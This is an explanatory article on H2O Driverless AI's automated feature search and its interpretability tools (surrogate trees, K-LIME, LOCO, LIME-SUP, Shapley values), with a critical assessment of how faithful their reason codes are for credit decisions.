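# H2O Driverless AI and its machine learning interpretability module

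## What Driverless AI is and how it builds a model

H2O Driverless AI is a commercial program that builds predictive models from tables of data with little human work. H2O.ai, a California software company already known for its free machine learning library H2O, released it in 2017 and sells it to banks, insurers and other large firms. The program's machine learning interpretability (MLI) module produces charts and lists of reasons meant to show why a model made a prediction.

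A typical table for such a program has one row for each past loan. Its columns hold the borrower's income, card balance and payment history, and a last column (the target) records whether the borrower repaid. The model learns to predict the target from the rest. Each input column that a model uses is a feature. Income and card balance are original features, because they come from the user's data. Balance divided by income is a transformed feature, and somebody has to think of it. Feature engineering is the work of building such columns so that a model can predict better. Candel (2018), in *The Making of H2O Driverless AI*, rates its effect on accuracy far above that of adjusting a model's settings. (Arno Candel is H2O.ai's chief technology officer.)

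People who can choose good features, model types and settings for machine learning are scarce. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software makes these choices in their place. H2O's free library already had an AutoML tool for tuning settings and combining models, so Driverless AI was mainly meant to automate feature engineering too.

Models this accurate are hard to understand. When H2O.ai designed the program, gradient boosting machines were winning most of the non-image contests on Kaggle, a website that runs public prediction contests. A gradient boosting machine adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A person can follow one tree but can hardly follow the sum of several hundred, which is why users want explanations. A global explanation describes a model's overall behaviour, such as which features matter most across all borrowers.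 A local explanation describes a single prediction, such as why the model gave one applicant a high risk of default.

### Launch and later versions

Candel dates the project to January 2017, when Sri Ambati, H2O.ai's chief executive, sketched the product on a whiteboard. The sketch had three knobs in the middle, for accuracy, speed and interpretability. Interpretability was therefore part of the design from the start, but as a setting that users could turn down. In March, Patrick Hall assembled a team to work on explaining models. In May, Dmitry Larko, who held Kaggle's top rank of grandmaster, contributed the first version of the feature search.

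H2O.ai unveiled the program on 6 July 2017. SiliconANGLE's *H2O.ai launches a new tool to automate AI development* (2017) presented it as an answer to the shortage of AI specialists and named DataRobot, a startup that had recently raised $54 million, as a rival. The article also described ready-made models and automatic tuning of neural networks. This description hardly matches Candel's account, in which the core of the program was a search for features, which it tested with boosted trees, and neural networks were added the following year.

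Version 1.0 came out in late September 2017. On 27 September the company announced a joint offering with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which put the program on NVIDIA's DGX machines, which have several graphics processors. In the press release, *H2Oai NVIDIA Bring Fast Accurate Interpretable Driverless AI with Automated Machine Learning* (2017), the company promised predictions "in hours instead of days". According to Candel, the special hardware was always optional.

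During 2018 H2O.ai added Shapley values (a way of dividing a prediction among its features), neural networks for text columns, and a method for time series such as weekly sales. The *Change Log* (2024) lists more explanation tools, including a statistic for how strongly features interact, added in January 2024. It also records a rebuild on newer software that August, after which the same data and random seed could yield a different final model.

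Version 2.0 followed in March 2025. The current release is 2.5.2, dated 30 October 2026, and H2O.ai promises to support it until October 2027, according to *Driverless AI prior releases*. The company urges anyone on version 2.3 or older to upgrade because of a critical security flaw. Recent work looks mostly like maintenance. The November entry in the *H2O AI Managed Cloud release notes* (2026) covers security fixes and experimental support for another type of processor. In September 2026 H2O.ai also introduced TabH2O on its cloud, an optional pretrained model offered alongside Driverless AI. It takes labelled and unlabelled rows together and returns predictions. Interpretability still has its own chapter in the current manual, *Using Driverless AI* (2026).

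### From a table to a finished pipeline

In the original search, as Candel describes it, the program creates features based on which ones were useful in earlier models. It trains a model to test their predictive power, discards the weak ones, and repeats until the score stops improving. H2O.ai explains the full procedure in *Genetic Algorithm in Driverless AI*, a manual page for version 1.10. That version has reached its end of life, but the options listed for 2.x in H2O.ai's *Training Settings* are part of the same procedure.

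The user loads a table, names the target column, and sets three dials from 1 to 10 for accuracy, time and interpretability. The program uses these settings to decide how many rounds to run and how many models to build. If the target is a quantity, such as a price, the program also tries transformations of it, such as its logarithm, and keeps whichever works best.

Next, Driverless AI creates a starting population of candidates, which H2O.ai calls "individuals". Each individual consists of a list of feature transformations and the type and settings of a model. Each transformation, with its parameters, is a "gene". The first individuals use fairly simple transformations, including target encoding, which replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome among rows in that category. Other individuals get random settings. The program may include a generalized linear model (GLM),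 which adds up features multiplied by fixed coefficients and may pass the sum through a fixed function. It also adds a model that predicts the same value for every row, as a baseline for the scores.

The program then builds each individual's features, trains its model on part of the rows and scores it by its prediction error on the rest. It compares individuals in a tournament, keeps about half and replaces the others with altered copies of the winners. It makes these copies by adding, removing or adjusting a transformation, or by changing the model's settings. For new transformations, the program favours original columns that earlier models relied on heavily. It also drops features whose importance falls below a threshold, and it adds successful transformations to a pool from which other individuals can draw. The rounds continue until the score has stalled for a set number of rounds or the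 program reaches the maximum number allowed.

After a first phase of tuning, settings and features therefore evolve together. The program then uses the best individuals to train the final model. This is often an ensemble, meaning several models whose predictions the program combines. It can take a weighted average of the predictions or train another model to combine them.

The end product is a scoring pipeline, a Python or Java package that takes a raw row, builds the transformed features and returns a prediction. H2O.ai stresses in its *FAQ* that the exported pipeline involves no approximation.

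A log in the manual shows how many models the program may train even on a small table. The table has 1,000 rows and 11 columns, and the settings are 7 for accuracy, 2 for time and 8 for interpretability. The program splits the rows into three parts in two different ways, so scoring one candidate takes six models. Choosing a transformation of the target takes 18 models, and the first round of tuning takes 48, for eight candidates. Evolution may then run for ten rounds. If half the candidates are new in each round, that adds about 240 models, and the program allows for as many as 528. The final pipeline trains one recipe three times on different parts of the data and averages the results.

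### Guards against overfitting and leakage

Comparing several hundred models on a thousand rows risks overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its data that will not recur. When so many models are scored on the same held-out rows, the best score is partly due to luck.

The program relies mainly on cross-validation to keep a single lucky split from deciding the result. It divides the rows into parts and holds each part out in turn. It also rescores candidates on random resamples of the held-out rows. For the same reason, H2O.ai advises users, in *Experiment Settings*, against supplying a single validation table of their own. Users can still supply a separate test table. The program never trains on it, so the score there is the one a careful user should look at.

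Target encoding needs its own safeguard because it builds a feature from the outcomes the model is meant to predict. If a postcode has only one borrower, that borrower's encoded value would be the outcome itself. The program avoids this by computing each row's value from other parts of the data. If the encoded feature's relationship to the outcome reverses between training and validation, the program can add further splits or drop the encoding.

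Leakage occurs when the training table contains information that will be missing when the model makes real predictions. For example, the date a loan went to debt collectors predicts default very well but is useless for judging a new applicant. Driverless AI looks for such columns by training a quick model on the original data. For a yes-or-no target, it measures AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For a numeric target, it uses R², the share of variation in the target that the model accounts for.

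With the default thresholds in *Training Settings*, the program tests columns one at a time only if the quick model scores above 0.95. It then reports any column that scores above 0.8 alone, but removes a column only if it scores above 0.999. A column that predicts the target with an AUC of 0.98 will therefore produce a warning and stay in the model unless somebody acts on the warning. A weaker leak that lifts the quick model only to 0.93 doesn't trigger the column tests. The program also skips the leakage check for time series. The check is a reasonable way to catch gross mistakes, but it can't replace a person who knows where the columns came from.

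The user also has to tell the program when rows are grouped. H2O.ai's example is a table of pneumonia diagnoses with several rows per patient. If one patient's rows fall on both sides of a split, the model can score well by recognising the patient. The user can prevent this by naming the patient's identifier as the "fold column", which makes the program keep each patient's rows together.

Driverless AI also checks for columns that differ between the training and test tables. It trains a classifier to predict which table a row came from, and treats a column as shifted if it makes that prediction easy. By default, the program can drop a column with an extreme shift, which slightly qualifies H2O.ai's assurance that results are the same with or without a test table.

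Two runs of Driverless AI on the same data can give different results, because the option for reproducible results is off by default. H2O.ai presents this variation as a useful sign of how uncertain the results are. It is awkward for anyone who has to explain a model, however, since a second run may select different features and so produce different reasons.

### How well it predicts

H2O.ai's best-known evidence for Driverless AI comes from Kaggle. Candel reports that version 0.8 reached the top 2.3% of a contest in one hour with no human adjustment. Version 1.4.2, released in December 2018, came 10th, in the top 0.3%, matching Larko's rank.

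These runs were retrospective, since the contest, which Candel does not name, dates from 2016, before the product existed. Some of H2O.ai's grandmasters, including Larko, had competed in it, and Candel writes that they took two months and hundreds of submissions to "barely beat" version 0.8. Larko then supplied the library of techniques from which the feature search grew. The runs therefore show that software can repeat in an hour much of what experts worked out over weeks. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a table that none of its designers had seen. The contest was also a favourable choice because, according to Candel, feature engineering was especially helpful in it.

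Independent evidence would be more conclusive than the Kaggle figures. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (Scriven, Kedziora and colleagues, 2022) surveys free and commercial tools and finds too few academic case studies of AutoML in particular industries to support broad claims. It advises scepticism towards vendors' own material, especially where the source code is confidential. Driverless AI is a closed commercial product, so this advice applies to the Kaggle figures.

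### What the interpretability dial changes

Navdeep Gill, who worked on H2O.ai's MLI module, concedes in *Toward AutoML for Regulated Industry with H2O Driverless AI* (2019) that AutoML systems "can create extremely complex models" and that this complexity can be a barrier to interpretability. The company's main remedy is the interpretability dial, which affects the model itself before any explanations are produced.

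Low settings of the interpretability dial allow neural networks, large ensembles and features built from many columns. High settings favour linear models, decision trees and single models, with fewer features. They also restrict the program to simpler transformations, as H2O.ai notes in *Automatic Feature Engineering*. At settings of 6 and above, the program selects features before the search starts. It shuffles the values of one column at a time, measures how much the model's score worsens, and discards the column if the score does not clearly worsen. The minimum importance a feature needs to be kept also depends on the dial.

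At an interpretability setting of 7 or above, the program adds monotonicity constraints, which let the prediction move in only one direction as a feature rises. For example, a constrained model of house prices cannot predict a lower price for a larger plot when everything else stays the same. The program forces the relationship upwards if the correlation between the feature and the target is above 0.1, and downwards if it is below −0.1. Otherwise it leaves the feature unconstrained.

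This makes a model easier to defend, but the guarantee is limited, partly because the direction comes from the training data. If risk falls with age up to fifty and then rises, a modest overall correlation is enough for the program to impose a single direction on the whole range. Users who know the subject better can set the directions by hand.

The constraint also applies to the features the model receives, which may be transformed versions of the original columns. In the log described above, interpretability was set to 8 and the constraints were on, but the program could still build features from combinations of columns. If predicted risk must rise with card balance and fall with balance multiplied by income, the prediction can move either way as the balance grows without breaking either rule.

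To make the whole pipeline monotonic, H2O.ai's *Monotonicity Constraints* also recommends forbidding features built from more than one column, stopping the program from turning numbers into categories, and dropping features that correlate little with the target. A ready-made recipe applies such settings with one click. Gill describes a "compliant" mode, also turned on with one click, that restricts the program to single, interpretable models and severely limits feature engineering. The user has to turn on either one. Gill notes that the program by default used an ensemble of several model types, which is "likely undesirable from an interpretability perspective".

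Transformed features are a large part of the difficulty. H2O.ai's *Driverless AI Transformations* gives the example 32_NumToCatTE:BILL_AMT1:EDUCATION:MARRIAGE:SEX.0. To compute this feature, the program sorts a bill amount into ranges, crosses the ranges with education, marital status and sex, and replaces each combination with the average outcome of past customers who shared it. The resulting number may predict well, but if it raises an applicant's predicted risk, there is no simple way to say which of the four columns was responsible. An explanation in terms of the transformed feature can follow the model's arithmetic exactly, but the applicant won't understand it. The applicant could read an explanation based on the four original columns, but producing one requires either a rule for dividing the credit among them or a simpler model that approximates the real one.

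## Explaining a model with simpler models: K-LIME, decision trees and reason codes

The oldest explanation tools in Driverless AI use a surrogate model, which is a simpler, readable model that imitates the finished pipeline. The program runs the training rows through the pipeline, then trains the surrogate to reproduce the pipeline's predictions from the original columns. People read the surrogate to learn about the pipeline.

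H2O.ai published the booklet *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI* (Hall, Gill and colleagues, 2017) in the same month as version 1.0 and reissued it in June 2026. The booklet defines g as the whole pipeline, including feature engineering. This avoids the problem of a feature such as the bill amount crossed with education, marital status and sex, because the surrogate normally never receives it and has to explain g's predictions with the four original columns. The method also works on models built in other software, because it needs only a table that includes their predictions.

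Anything a user learns from h is, strictly speaking, a fact about h. Whether it also holds for g depends on fidelity, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does.

### The decision tree surrogate

A decision tree sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the customer paid late in a given month. All rows in the same final group, called a leaf, get the same prediction. Driverless AI trains one such tree on g's predictions and draws it as a flow chart. In version 1.8, the tree had three levels of splits by default and five at most, according to *MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments*. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, so the chart can show at most eight different predictions, even if g's predictions differ for thousands of customers.

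Hall and colleagues use a public set of credit card records as their running example. Its columns PAY_0, PAY_2, PAY_3 and so on record how late the customer was in different months. The surrogate tree splits first on PAY_0 and uses it again at the third level, so they infer that PAY_0 is probably the most important feature in g. Customers who were on time in both PAY_0 and PAY_2 land in the leaf with the lowest risk. The leaf with the highest risk holds customers who were late in PAY_0 and PAY_5 and whose payment in another column was under 16,520. The line leading to that leaf is thin because few customers take the path.

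They also infer interactions from the tree, meaning cases where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. PAY_2 sits below PAY_0, so they take the two to interact. The order of the splits is weak evidence for this, because a model that added the effects of the two features, with no interaction, could also produce a tree with one below the other. Stronger evidence would be a feature that mattered on one branch and not on the other. The example has a little of this, since PAY_2 comes after on-time payment and PAY_5 after late payment. But payment records in different months tend to be similar, and one column may have given only a slightly better split than another.

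Hall and colleagues warn that there are "few guarantees" that the tree accurately represents g. The program displays the tree's root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between its predictions and g's. Because this is an average, it can be small even when the tree is badly wrong about a small group of customers. According to the *Change Log*, H2O.ai added charts in August 2023 that plot the surrogate's predictions so that users can inspect the fit more closely. When a user selects one customer, the program highlights that customer's path through the tree. The path shows how the tree reached its prediction, but users can easily mistake it for how g reached its own. g may contain several hundred trees, and none of them has to look like this one.

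### K-LIME

Eight leaves are too few to explain individual decisions. For reason codes, H2O.ai developed K-LIME, a variant of LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It generates artificial rows, runs them through g, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to rows close to the case being explained. Its weakness is that the artificial rows may not resemble real data. Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, trained a neural network to predict length along a spiral from points lying on it. At the point they examined, LIME gave high importance to the wrong coordinate because it had sampled places off the spiral, where the network had no training data. In lending, the equivalent would be an artificial applicant with a combination of income and debts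 that no real person has.

K-LIME uses only real rows. H2O.ai sets out the procedure in *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, from the manual for version 1.10:

1. The program trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on g's predictions and uses it to rank the features. It keeps the top quarter for clustering, up to a maximum that the user can set. With six features or fewer, it keeps them all.
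2. K-means clustering divides the training rows into K groups. It starts from K centre points, assigns each row to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats.
3. In each cluster, the program fits a GLM to g's predictions. It also fits one global GLM to all the rows.
4. If a cluster has fewer than 20 rows, the global GLM takes the place of a local one.
5. The program tries different values of K and keeps the one whose GLMs together reproduce g's predictions best, as measured by R².

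The last step has to compare the surrogates with g, not with what customers actually did. Hall and colleagues wrote the formula with the actual outcomes in the 2017 edition of the booklet, but the 2026 edition and the manuals use the model's predictions. The original was probably a notation error, but the difference matters because a surrogate could predict defaults well and still work quite differently from g.

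Everyone in a cluster shares one set of coefficients, so two customers in it with the same values get the same reasons. But "local" here means a whole cluster. If 30,000 customers fall into ten clusters of equal size, each GLM averages over 3,000 people. A customer near the edge of a cluster may have more in common with people in the next one.

K-LIME was the default method in version 1.8. By version 1.10, users had to switch it on, though H2O.ai still lists it first among the interpretability tools on its product page, *H2O Driverless AI*.

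### Reason codes, and the case of row 62

A GLM is easy to take apart. In the form K-LIME uses here, the surrogate's prediction for a customer is

h(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

where b₀ is the intercept, the x's are the customer's feature values and the other b's are the coefficients for that customer's cluster. Each product of a coefficient and a value is a reason code. The program ranks these products and writes them out in English.

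The manual gives the example of an invented customer with a debt-to-income ratio of 30, a credit score of 600 and savings of 1,000. The coefficients are 0.01, 0.0005 and 0.0002, so the contributions are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. With an intercept of 0.1, K-LIME predicts 0.9, while Driverless AI predicts 0.85. The coefficients are odd, since a better credit score raises the risk of default, but the example shows that a reason's rank can depend on where its scale starts. The 0.3 for credit score compares this customer with somebody whose score is zero, which no real customer has. If the scale started at 500, the lowest score in the manual's example, the customer would have 100 points, the contribution would fall to 0.05, and the intercept would rise to 0.35. Credit score would drop from joint first reason to last, although every prediction would stay the same.

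Hall and colleagues also work through a customer from the credit card records, row 62, who did go on to default. Driverless AI predicted a probability of 0.740 and K-LIME 0.817. The intercept was 0.418. The customer was two months late in all five of the leading features:

| Feature | Contribution in the booklet's equation | Place in the booklet's ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| PAY_0 | 0.251 | 1 |
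| PAY_2 | 0.056 | 4 |
| PAY_3 | 0.041 | 2 |
| PAY_5 | 0.037 | 3 |
| PAY_6 | 0.019 | 5 |

With the intercept, these add up to 0.822, so the remaining features must lower the total by 0.005. Hall and colleagues call K-LIME's prediction an acceptable approximation and conclude that the reason codes are likely to be accurate. But the two predictions differ by 0.077, which is more than any listed contribution except PAY_0's. PAY_0's contribution is over three times that difference, so its reason code looks reasonably solid. The other four contributions total only 0.153, about twice the difference.

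The equation and the ranked list also put PAY_2, PAY_3 and PAY_5 in different orders. At least one order is wrong, and the fit is too loose to tell which. The largest and smallest of the three contributions differ by only 0.019, a quarter of the gap between the two predictions. A US lender, who must tell a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal, could not safely rank these three.

Even if the two models' predictions matched perfectly, the reasons could still be wrong. If h overstated one contribution by 0.1 and understated another by 0.1, the total would be unaffected. Correlated features make such errors more likely, because a GLM can shift weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions. Hall and colleagues warn that strong correlation can degrade K-LIME's explanations, and they tell users to check the plot of both models' predictions, the cluster's R² and the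 fit for the individual customer. These checks are sensible, but they all compare total predictions rather than contributions. In January 2018, H2O.ai also added an estimated standard deviation for each reason code, available in stand-alone mode, according to the *H2O Driverless AI Release Notes*.

### Leaving one feature out

Where a GLM fits badly, Hall and colleagues suggest using leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance, which measures how much a prediction changes without one feature (covariate). For a yes-or-no or numeric target, Driverless AI calculates this on the random forest surrogate, not on g. A forest can fit curves and interactions that a GLM misses. Driverless AI removes the contribution of every rule that involves the feature, in every tree, and subtracts the original prediction from the result.

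The manual applies LOCO to the same invented customer. Without the debt-to-income ratio, the prediction rises from 0.85 to 0.99. Without the credit score, it falls to 0.73, and without the savings balance, it falls to 0.82. The program then drops the signs of these changes and divides each by the largest, which gives importances of 1, 0.86 and 0.21.

K-LIME listed this customer's debt-to-income ratio as a leading reason for the high risk, at +0.3, but under LOCO the same feature lowered the risk. The numbers are only illustrative, and the methods can disagree because they use different baselines (a value of zero for K-LIME, a missing value for LOCO). Still, a user who looked at the scaled importances would see debt-to-income at the top under both methods and might well take that as confirmation.

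For row 62, LOCO's top five features are PAY_0, PAY_5, PAY_6, PAY_2 and BILL_AMT1. Hall and colleagues think the overlap with K-LIME makes it "extremely likely" that the four payment features are the most important for this customer. PAY_3, second in K-LIME's ranking, is not among LOCO's five. Agreement between the GLM and the forest is some evidence of importance, especially for PAY_0, but both models only approximate g, and neither calculation reruns g on an altered record.

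H2O.ai acknowledges in the manual that it is difficult to calculate an error rate that would flag questionable LOCO values. So when K-LIME's error is too large, the suggested fallback, LOCO, has no comparable error to check. The charts added in 2023 help somewhat because they also cover the forest, but they too concern its predictions, not the LOCO values.

### The Wells Fargo comparison

In June 2018, four members of the model risk group at the US bank Wells Fargo tested K-LIME against their own method. In *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018) object that K-means groups customers by their resemblance to each other, without regard to how the model treats them, and that it can produce different clusters from different starting points. The first objection applies slightly less to later versions of Driverless AI,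 where the forest surrogate helps to choose the clustering features, but the boundaries between clusters still take no account of g.

LIME-SUP puts the boundaries where a linear surrogate stops fitting. The main version begins with one linear model of g's predictions for all rows. It then tries splitting the rows on each feature and keeps the split that lets two separate linear models fit best. It repeats this within each part, prunes splits that add little, and fits a final linear model in each leaf. (A second version looks for places where the slopes of g change.)

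Hu and colleagues first simulated 50,000 rows from a known formula with six features and trained a gradient boosting machine on them. The predicted outcome rose with one feature until that feature reached zero, then fell. A straight line through this curve is nearly flat, so a linear surrogate would make the feature look irrelevant. LIME-SUP first split the data on this feature, close to zero, and fitted a rising line on one side and a falling line on the other. K-LIME's coefficients for the feature had no clear interpretation.

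They then repeated the comparison on two sets of the bank's own data. The R² values below measure how well each surrogate reproduced the boosted model's predictions on test rows:

| Data | LIME-SUP, main version | Best of three K-LIME variants |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.831 | 0.679 |
| Personal loans and credit lines | 0.754 | 0.588 |
| Home lending | 0.975 | 0.962 |

A single linear model scored only 0.27 in the simulation, so K-LIME's clusters greatly improved the fit, and LIME-SUP's regions improved it further. LIME-SUP's main version fit better than K-LIME even when Hu and colleagues measured the fit separately within each of K-LIME's clusters.

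Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation put K-LIME at a disadvantage, because the simulated features came from one bell-shaped cloud of points with no natural clusters. They also wrote their own version of K-LIME and fixed the number of clusters to match the number of leaves in LIME-SUP, whereas Driverless AI searches for the best number. This is a fair way to compare two methods of drawing the same number of regions, but the results don't measure how well H2O.ai's product performs. The near tie on home lending suggests that the choice of regions matters much less when a few linear models can reproduce almost everything the complex model does. The choice mattered a lot on the personal loans, where K-LIME failed to account for over 40% of the variation in the model's predictions.

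H2O.ai added an early test version of LIME-SUP to Driverless AI on 26 June 2018, within four weeks of the paper's date, as an alternative to K-LIME. The manual describes a simpler procedure than Wells Fargo's, in which the program uses the leaves of the decision tree surrogate as regions and fits a GLM in each. An ordinary tree splits where predictions differ, even if one straight line could account for the difference. Wells Fargo's results for its own tree may therefore not apply to H2O.ai's version.

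### Explaining a complex model or using a readable one

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the whole approach for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build interpretable models from the start, and that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. In a talk with the same title, Rudin (2020) added that interpretable models do not seem to be less accurate for such decisions, and can be more accurate because people who understand a model can find its mistakes.

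Hall and colleagues had already argued the opposite. They say that a linear model can be explained exactly, though its predictions are only approximately right. Machine learning can predict more accurately but allows only approximate explanations. They suggest that an approximate explanation of an "exact" model may be as valuable as an exact explanation of an approximate one, or more so. The argument has some merit, because a lender gains little from knowing precisely how a bad model works.

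Calling g "exact" is too generous, because in the booklet's own notation g only approximates an unknown true relationship. The surrogate h is therefore an approximation of an approximation. The trade is worth making only if g is appreciably more accurate than the best readable model and h stays close to g, and the booklet's argument establishes neither. Whether it is worth making also depends on what the explanation is for. If the surrogate tree splits first on the date a loan went to debt collectors, a developer has found a leak, even if the tree is only a rough copy of g. But a refused applicant needs a reason that holds for g, because one that holds only for h is wrong.

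Rudin's claim about accuracy is empirical and may hold for some datasets but not others. The Wells Fargo home lending data fit it well. Eight linear models reproduced 97.5% of the variation in the boosted model's predictions, so the bank could perhaps have used those eight directly and had exact explanations. Hu and colleagues also suggest LIME-SUP as a way of building models. On the personal loans, the best surrogate missed about a quarter of the variation. The boosted model may have captured a useful pattern there or fitted noise, but it is hard to say which because Hu and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

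If the surrogate h follows the model g very closely, a lender could often just use h, and if it doesn't, h is a poor guide to g. Surrogates are therefore useful mainly where a small gain in accuracy is worth real money and a roughly correct explanation is enough. That may be true of much marketing, but it is harder to argue when a lender is refusing credit.

Hall and colleagues also point out that many different models can predict about equally well from the same data, which is one reason explanations vary from model to model. This also supports Rudin's argument, because one of those models may be readable. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), which lists Driverless AI among the commercial packages with explanation tools, recommends combining explanations with interpretable models, debugging and checks for discriminatory effects. To measure how much accuracy they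 would lose with a readable model, Driverless AI users can run the program once at a low interpretability setting and once at a high one, then compare the two models on a test table.

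## Explaining a model from its own predictions: Shapley values and partial dependence

Driverless AI can also compute explanations directly from the finished pipeline g, so users need not worry whether a surrogate h copies it well. Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features, and partial dependence shows how predictions change as one feature changes. Both methods need predictions for cases that are not in the data, such as an applicant whose income is missing, and most objections to them concern how the program gets those predictions.

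### How Shapley values divide a prediction

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the features are the team members and the prediction is the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the prediction, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added.

Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.10 for an applicant when it receives no features, 0.30 with only feature A, 0.20 with only feature B, and 0.60 with both. If A comes first, it adds 0.20 and B then adds 0.30. If B comes first, it adds 0.10 and A then adds 0.40. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.20, which sum to the full rise of 0.50.

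For any number of features, *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* gives the formula

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (P − |S| − 1)! / P! ] × [ g(S ∪ {j}) − g(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of feature j, P is the number of features, and g(S) is the prediction when the model receives only the features in the set S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For feature A above, S is either empty or contains only B. Both sets have a weight of ½, so A's Shapley value is ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30.

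The formula leaves open how to define g(S), since a trained model normally needs a value in every column. One option is to fill the missing columns with values from other people and average the resulting predictions. For tree models, Driverless AI calls quicker functions built into XGBoost and LightGBM, the boosting libraries it uses. Where a tree splits on a missing feature, these functions follow both branches and weight each by the share of training rows that took it. This avoids evaluating every set of features separately, when 20 features have more than a million sets.

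*On the Art and Science* describes Shapley values as the only contributions that always add up to the prediction and are consistent, meaning that a feature's contribution cannot fall when the model changes to rely on it more. K-LIME missed the prediction for row 62 by 0.077, and Shapley values should have no such gap. But Shapley values are unique only for a given definition of g(S), and the choice of definition matters when features are correlated.

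For example, a table might hold both monthly and annual income, while the model uses only monthly income. An applicant's low income raises the predicted risk from an average of 0.20 to 0.30. If the program fills in missing columns with other applicants' values, monthly income gets the whole 0.10. If it estimates the missing columns from the known ones, each column gets 0.05, because annual income reveals monthly income. The first method is better for reason codes, because a lender should not cite a column the model ignores. But it also creates impossible applicants, such as one who earns 2,000 a month and 100,000 a year. The training data contained no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary, and those predictions still count towards the average.

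The tree method would also assign annual income a contribution of zero here, because no tree splits on it. A real boosted model would probably split on both columns, though, and the credit would then depend on which column each tree happened to use. The simplest remedy is to add up the contributions of closely related columns and report the total as one reason. For row 62, "several recent late payments" would be easier to defend than a ranking of five payment columns.

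### The baseline

K-LIME's reasons depend on where zero falls on a feature's scale. Shapley values don't have that problem, because they compare a customer with other people. In Driverless AI, they start from the model's average output over the training data, so the order of the reasons can still depend on who is in that data.

Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the risk for each point of debt-to-income ratio and 0.05 for each late payment. An applicant has a ratio of 40 and four late payments. Compared with the average applicant, who has a ratio of 25 and two late payments, this applicant's debt contributes 0.15 and the late payments 0.10. If the comparison is instead with approved applicants, who average a ratio of 22 and no late payments, debt contributes 0.18 and late payments 0.20, so late payments become the main reason.

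Both lists are correct. The first explains why the applicant's risk differs from the average, and the second explains why it differs from that of people who got the loan. A refused applicant would probably want the second, so a lender should choose the comparison group deliberately and use it consistently.

### Why the contributions may not add up to the probability

For a yes-or-no target, a boosted model adds up its trees' outputs as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Shapley values are on the same scale, so the user adds them to the baseline and converts the total x into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

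A contribution of +1 in log-odds therefore has no fixed size in percentage points. It can raise a customer's predicted probability from 12% to 27% or from 88% to 95%, depending on the rest of the total. In the two-feature case above, A would get about 1.57 and B about 1.03 in log-odds, nearly the same proportions as on the probability scale. But when features interact strongly, the two scales can rank reasons differently.

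If an ensemble combines one model that predicts 50% with another that predicts 88%, averaging their probabilities gives 69%, but averaging their log-odds gives 73%. Shapley values match only the second figure. In January 2021 H2O.ai made log-odds averaging the default for ensembles, according to the *Change Log*, so that the contributions would again lead to the predicted probability. For numeric targets, the sum of the Shapley values can be in transformed units, such as the logarithm of a price. In March 2021 the company stopped the program from tuning such transformations automatically, except when the interpretability setting is 5 or lower and the accuracy setting is 5 or higher.

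In the manual for version 1.10, *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page* also lists a "fast approximation" setting among the reasons why the sum may not match the prediction. The setting is on by default, so anyone who relies on exact addition has to turn it off for each Shapley tool.

Driverless AI does not produce Shapley plots for some models. *Interpreting a Model*, from the manual for version 1.6, excludes TensorFlow neural networks and RuleFit, which builds a linear model from rules found in trees. Version 1.8 also excluded custom models that could not report contributions. By version 1.9.3, FTRL, a kind of linear model that learns from one row at a time, was excluded too. All these exclusions still applied in version 1.10.

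### Getting back to the original columns

In July 2018, version 1.2.2 of Driverless AI offered Shapley values only for transformed features, such as the bill amount crossed with education, marital status and sex. In October 2019, H2O.ai added Shapley values for original features. The default method, which the company calls "naive", divides a transformed feature's Shapley value evenly among the original features it was built from. In the manual's example, a feature built from age and income has a Shapley value of 5, so each gets 2.5.

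H2O.ai justifies the even split by assuming that the columns are independent, but independent columns can still matter to very different degrees. If default rates in the age-and-income feature vary only with income, age still gets half the credit. If income raised the total by 6 and age lowered it by 1, the even split would assign +2.5 to each, so age's contribution would have the wrong sign. With the four-column feature, sex gets a quarter of the value regardless of the data. The total stays correct, so checking that the contributions add up won't reveal these errors.

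Kernel SHAP, which H2O.ai added in July 2020, avoids the even split by treating the whole pipeline as a closed box:

1. It switches some of a customer's original columns "off" by replacing their values with ones from other rows.
2. It runs the altered rows through the pipeline and records the predictions.
3. It repeats this for many combinations of columns.
4. It fits a linear regression that predicts the results from which columns were on. The regression gives the most weight to combinations with almost all columns on or almost all off.

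If the regression uses these weights and every possible combination, its coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice the method has to sample combinations, so it only estimates those values, and it is slow because each combination needs new predictions. It also creates impossible applicants, for the reason given above. Unlike the even split, though, it can base age's share on age's effect in the pipeline.

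Users have to turn on Kernel SHAP. The exported Java pipeline, which many firms would use to score live applications, supports the naive method for original features. *H2O Sonar Demo of Driverless AI MOJO Models* shows that Sonar, H2O.ai's separate explanation library, applies the same even split to exported pipelines. A bank could therefore check its reasons with Kernel SHAP during development but send customers reasons from the even split. The cleanest solution is to avoid transformed features, which leaves nothing to split. In January 2021, H2O.ai added a recipe for this, a monotonic boosting model that uses only original numeric columns.

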